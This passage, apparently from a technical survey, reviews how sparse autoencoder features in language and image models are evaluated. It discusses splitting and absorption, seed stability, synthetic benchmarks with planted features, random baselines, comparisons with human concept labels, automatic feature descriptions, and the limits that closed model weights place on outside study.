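Changing the dictionary's size changes the features too. A feature for dogs in a small dictionary may become several features for breeds in a larger one, which researchers call splitting. In absorption, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Paulo and Belrose describe a feature for words starting with L that may stay inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature. Sparse training encourages this because it penalizes one active feature that contains both "lion" and "starts with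 L" less than two separate active features. Someone testing the general feature against labels would find exceptions that seem arbitrary.

Peng and colleagues argue that this instability is expected when dictionaries are too small to hold every atomic feature. Under their theory, a small dictionary recovers the most common atomic features and a larger one adds rarer ones. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on the outputs of two text-embedding models. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 percent of features matched, compared with at most 15 percent for principal components.

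The theory also predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its parts. Peng and colleagues tested this on hierarchies of word prefixes, geography and species. Recovery at every level was highest in one of the two largest dictionaries, and some general features became harder to find before they returned.

These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. Seventy percent of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or roughly 2 percent of the largest dictionary, so most of its features could still depend on the seed. Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't prove that the features belong to the model. If sparsity favors "red cube" over "red" and "cube", every run may find "red cube" even if the model represents the color and the shape separately.

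### Models with planted answers

Researchers can create ground truth by generating artificial embeddings from features they chose themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions and made each artificial embedding by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

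When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched three out of 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them. TopK keeps a fixed number of features for each embedding, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones.

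Independent features are unrealistic, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made the features in *SynthSAEBench* correlated and hierarchical. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and many can be active only when a parent feature is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They gave the autoencoders only 4,096 features because they expect real models to have more concepts than any autoencoder can represent. The best type of autoencoder detected when the planted features were active with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with the correct labels. The type that reconstructed the embeddings most accurately was poor at finding the features, so accurate reconstruction is not evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right concepts.

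Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the benchmark a lower-bound test because a method that fails when every feature is a straight direction is unlikely to work on a real model. This reasoning holds only if the benchmark is easier than a real model in every important way. They estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 2,304 dimensions. If that model has far fewer features, the benchmark is harder in this respect. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, and that real networks may contain phenomena nobody has thought to include.

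Researchers can also build a whole network with known internals. A compiler can turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows where the network stores each variable. InterpBench (2024) provides semi-synthetic transformers for testing methods that trace a network's computations, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say it isn't directly applicable to sparse autoencoders. A method may work on such a network because the network's designers stored the variables tidily, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

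Models trained on board games are closer to real language models because nobody designs their internals. But researchers know only the state of the board. As in the Othello example, that is a fact about the input, and the network may represent it in other terms.

### Comparing trained features with random ones

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well autoencoders score if their training can't teach them much about the right directions. In their "soft-frozen" baseline, each decoder vector starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are their headline results:

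| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of probes on single features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They describe this as a criticism of the measures, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

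However, the soft-frozen vectors are less random than they sound, because a cosine of 0.8 allows each one to turn by up to 37°. In Gemma-2-2B, the closest of 73,728 random vectors to any given target would have a cosine of about 0.1 with that target. Turning that vector 37° toward the target raises the cosine to nearly 0.7, which is about the threshold for a match in the studies of random seeds. The soft-frozen autoencoders could therefore have learned approximate versions of many real features.

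A stricter baseline keeps the decoder vectors completely fixed. This lowered the explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58 and the score for changing single facts to between 0.57 and 0.62. In at least one setting, probes on single features still had an accuracy of 0.70, the same as before. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a labeled concept by chance.

Untrained language models are also a useful control. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, Heap and colleagues showed in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can produce features with plausible descriptions.

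### Human concepts as a partial check

Rocchi and colleagues use human labels to evaluate sparse autoencoders on image models. They train a concept bottleneck model on labeled concepts, take its weight vector for each concept, and try to rebuild that vector as a weighted sum of a few autoencoder vectors, with no negative weights. They call this a "partial sanity check" because an autoencoder may also find concepts that nobody labeled.

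They tested six types of autoencoder on three image models and compared a trained TopK autoencoder with a random one. Coverage is the share of the human concept vectors' squared length that the sums reproduce. R² measures how well a linear model can predict the human concepts' strengths from the autoencoder's features, and alignment measures how closely individual features match individual concepts. These are the results for DINOv2:

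| Dataset | Autoencoder | Coverage | R² | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Trained | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet | Random | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| CUB | Trained | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| CUB | Random | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

Random vectors point in all directions, so sums of them can reach almost any target, and the random autoencoder would score better if coverage were the only measure. Rocchi and colleagues therefore recommend using all the measures together. On ImageNet, the trained autoencoder scores clearly better on the other two. On CUB, the differences are small, and a linear model can predict the bird concepts fairly well even from random features.

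The trained autoencoder's coverage of 0.01 is still surprising, because the method assumes that a good dictionary should contain the human concepts. Perhaps DINOv2 doesn't represent these concepts as sums of the autoencoder's vectors. But the reference vectors could also be wrong, even where the labels are right, because they are classifier weights, which can point away from the direction in which a concept changes an embedding. The check can't distinguish these explanations.

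### Checking automatic descriptions

Most features from a sparse autoencoder have no label, so researchers ask another model to describe them. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) tested this method on computer-generated faces with known attributes. They trained a linear probe for each attribute and used its weights as a concept vector. They gave GPT-4.1 images with high and low scores along that vector, and it described the difference. It then used the description to predict which new images would have high scores.

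Predictions from the generated descriptions had an F1 score of 85.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. Making artificial pairs of faces that differed only in the concept raised this to 87.5 percent. Predictions from the true labels scored only 88.2 percent, presumably because the probes were imperfect, so the descriptions were nearly as useful as the right answers. But a high score doesn't prove that a description is right, since "man" might predict a vector for beards quite well if most of the men in the images have beards.

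On real images, Meissen and colleagues described features from sparse autoencoders, which have no known correct descriptions. The best F1 scores were about 70 percent for microscope images of tissue and 71 percent for satellite images. The descriptions may be wrong, the features may have no simple meaning, or GPT-4.1 may be unable to see the relevant detail. The success on faces can't show which explanation is right, because those vectors came from attributes that people had already named.

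In the tissue images, one feature appeared to represent weak staining but could be most active on empty slides, so a description based only on the highest-scoring images would miss the staining. For both kinds of real image, choosing examples from a wider range of scores worked better than using the most extreme ones.

### Should human labels be the standard?

Human labels are useful because they fix the answer before the test begins, which no other standard does for a real model. Measures that seem to avoid labels can be badly misleading. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six common measures of autoencoder quality and found that two should not be used. At some settings, scores on these two measures fell as the autoencoders trained, so an untrained autoencoder would look better than a trained one. The most reliable measure uses probes trained to predict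 human labels from a few features, across 113 labeled datasets.

Where possible, Chanin also compared the measures with planted features, which is the most direct check available. He couldn't do this for automatic descriptions, because artificial features have no meaning in ordinary language, or for the test of changing single facts, which needs a real language model. The measures also ranked similar autoencoders inconsistently. The average rank correlation between measures was only 0.08, compared with 0.44 for autoencoders that were deliberately very different.

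The objection to scoring methods against labels is that it rewards them for finding concepts people already name. Chanin gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter. An autoencoder that found both would describe the model correctly, but neither feature alone would match the label "letter L". Researchers who choose methods by these scores will tend to prefer those that reproduce human categories. A method would get no credit for finding a concept like "birds in hands", which CUB's labels omit.

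Peng and colleagues give a reason to think human categories aren't arbitrary. Nearly all languages have words for concepts such as "river", "red" and "to drink", and the researchers' theory suggests that efficient descriptions of similar situations will share many parts. If so, models and people should often arrive at the same concepts. But a language model learns from human text, so it could also pick up these concepts because people have words for them.

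Both sides have a point. Labels are a sensible standard for testing whether a model represents red, since that question is about a human concept. But they can't show what share of a model's concepts researchers have found, because nobody has a complete list of them.

### Models with closed weights

All of these tests need a model's embeddings. Many companies don't release the weights that produce them, but some sell embeddings as a service. Peng and colleagues, for example, used the output embeddings of Google's gemini-embedding-2, one of the two models in their study. An outsider can check whether such embeddings are additive, but can't examine the layers that produced them, change an activation partway through, or run a copy with random weights as a control.

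Outsiders usually see only the text a closed chatbot produces. They can test whether it answers questions about red spheres correctly, but a model that adds "red" to "sphere" and one that memorized every combination could give the same answers. The developers can examine the model's internals, and Korznikov and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders have been scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Everyone else has to rely on what the developers publish or extrapolate from open models. Extrapolating is risky because even the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 differed in whether the truth direction for "larger" statements agreed with the one for "smaller" statements.
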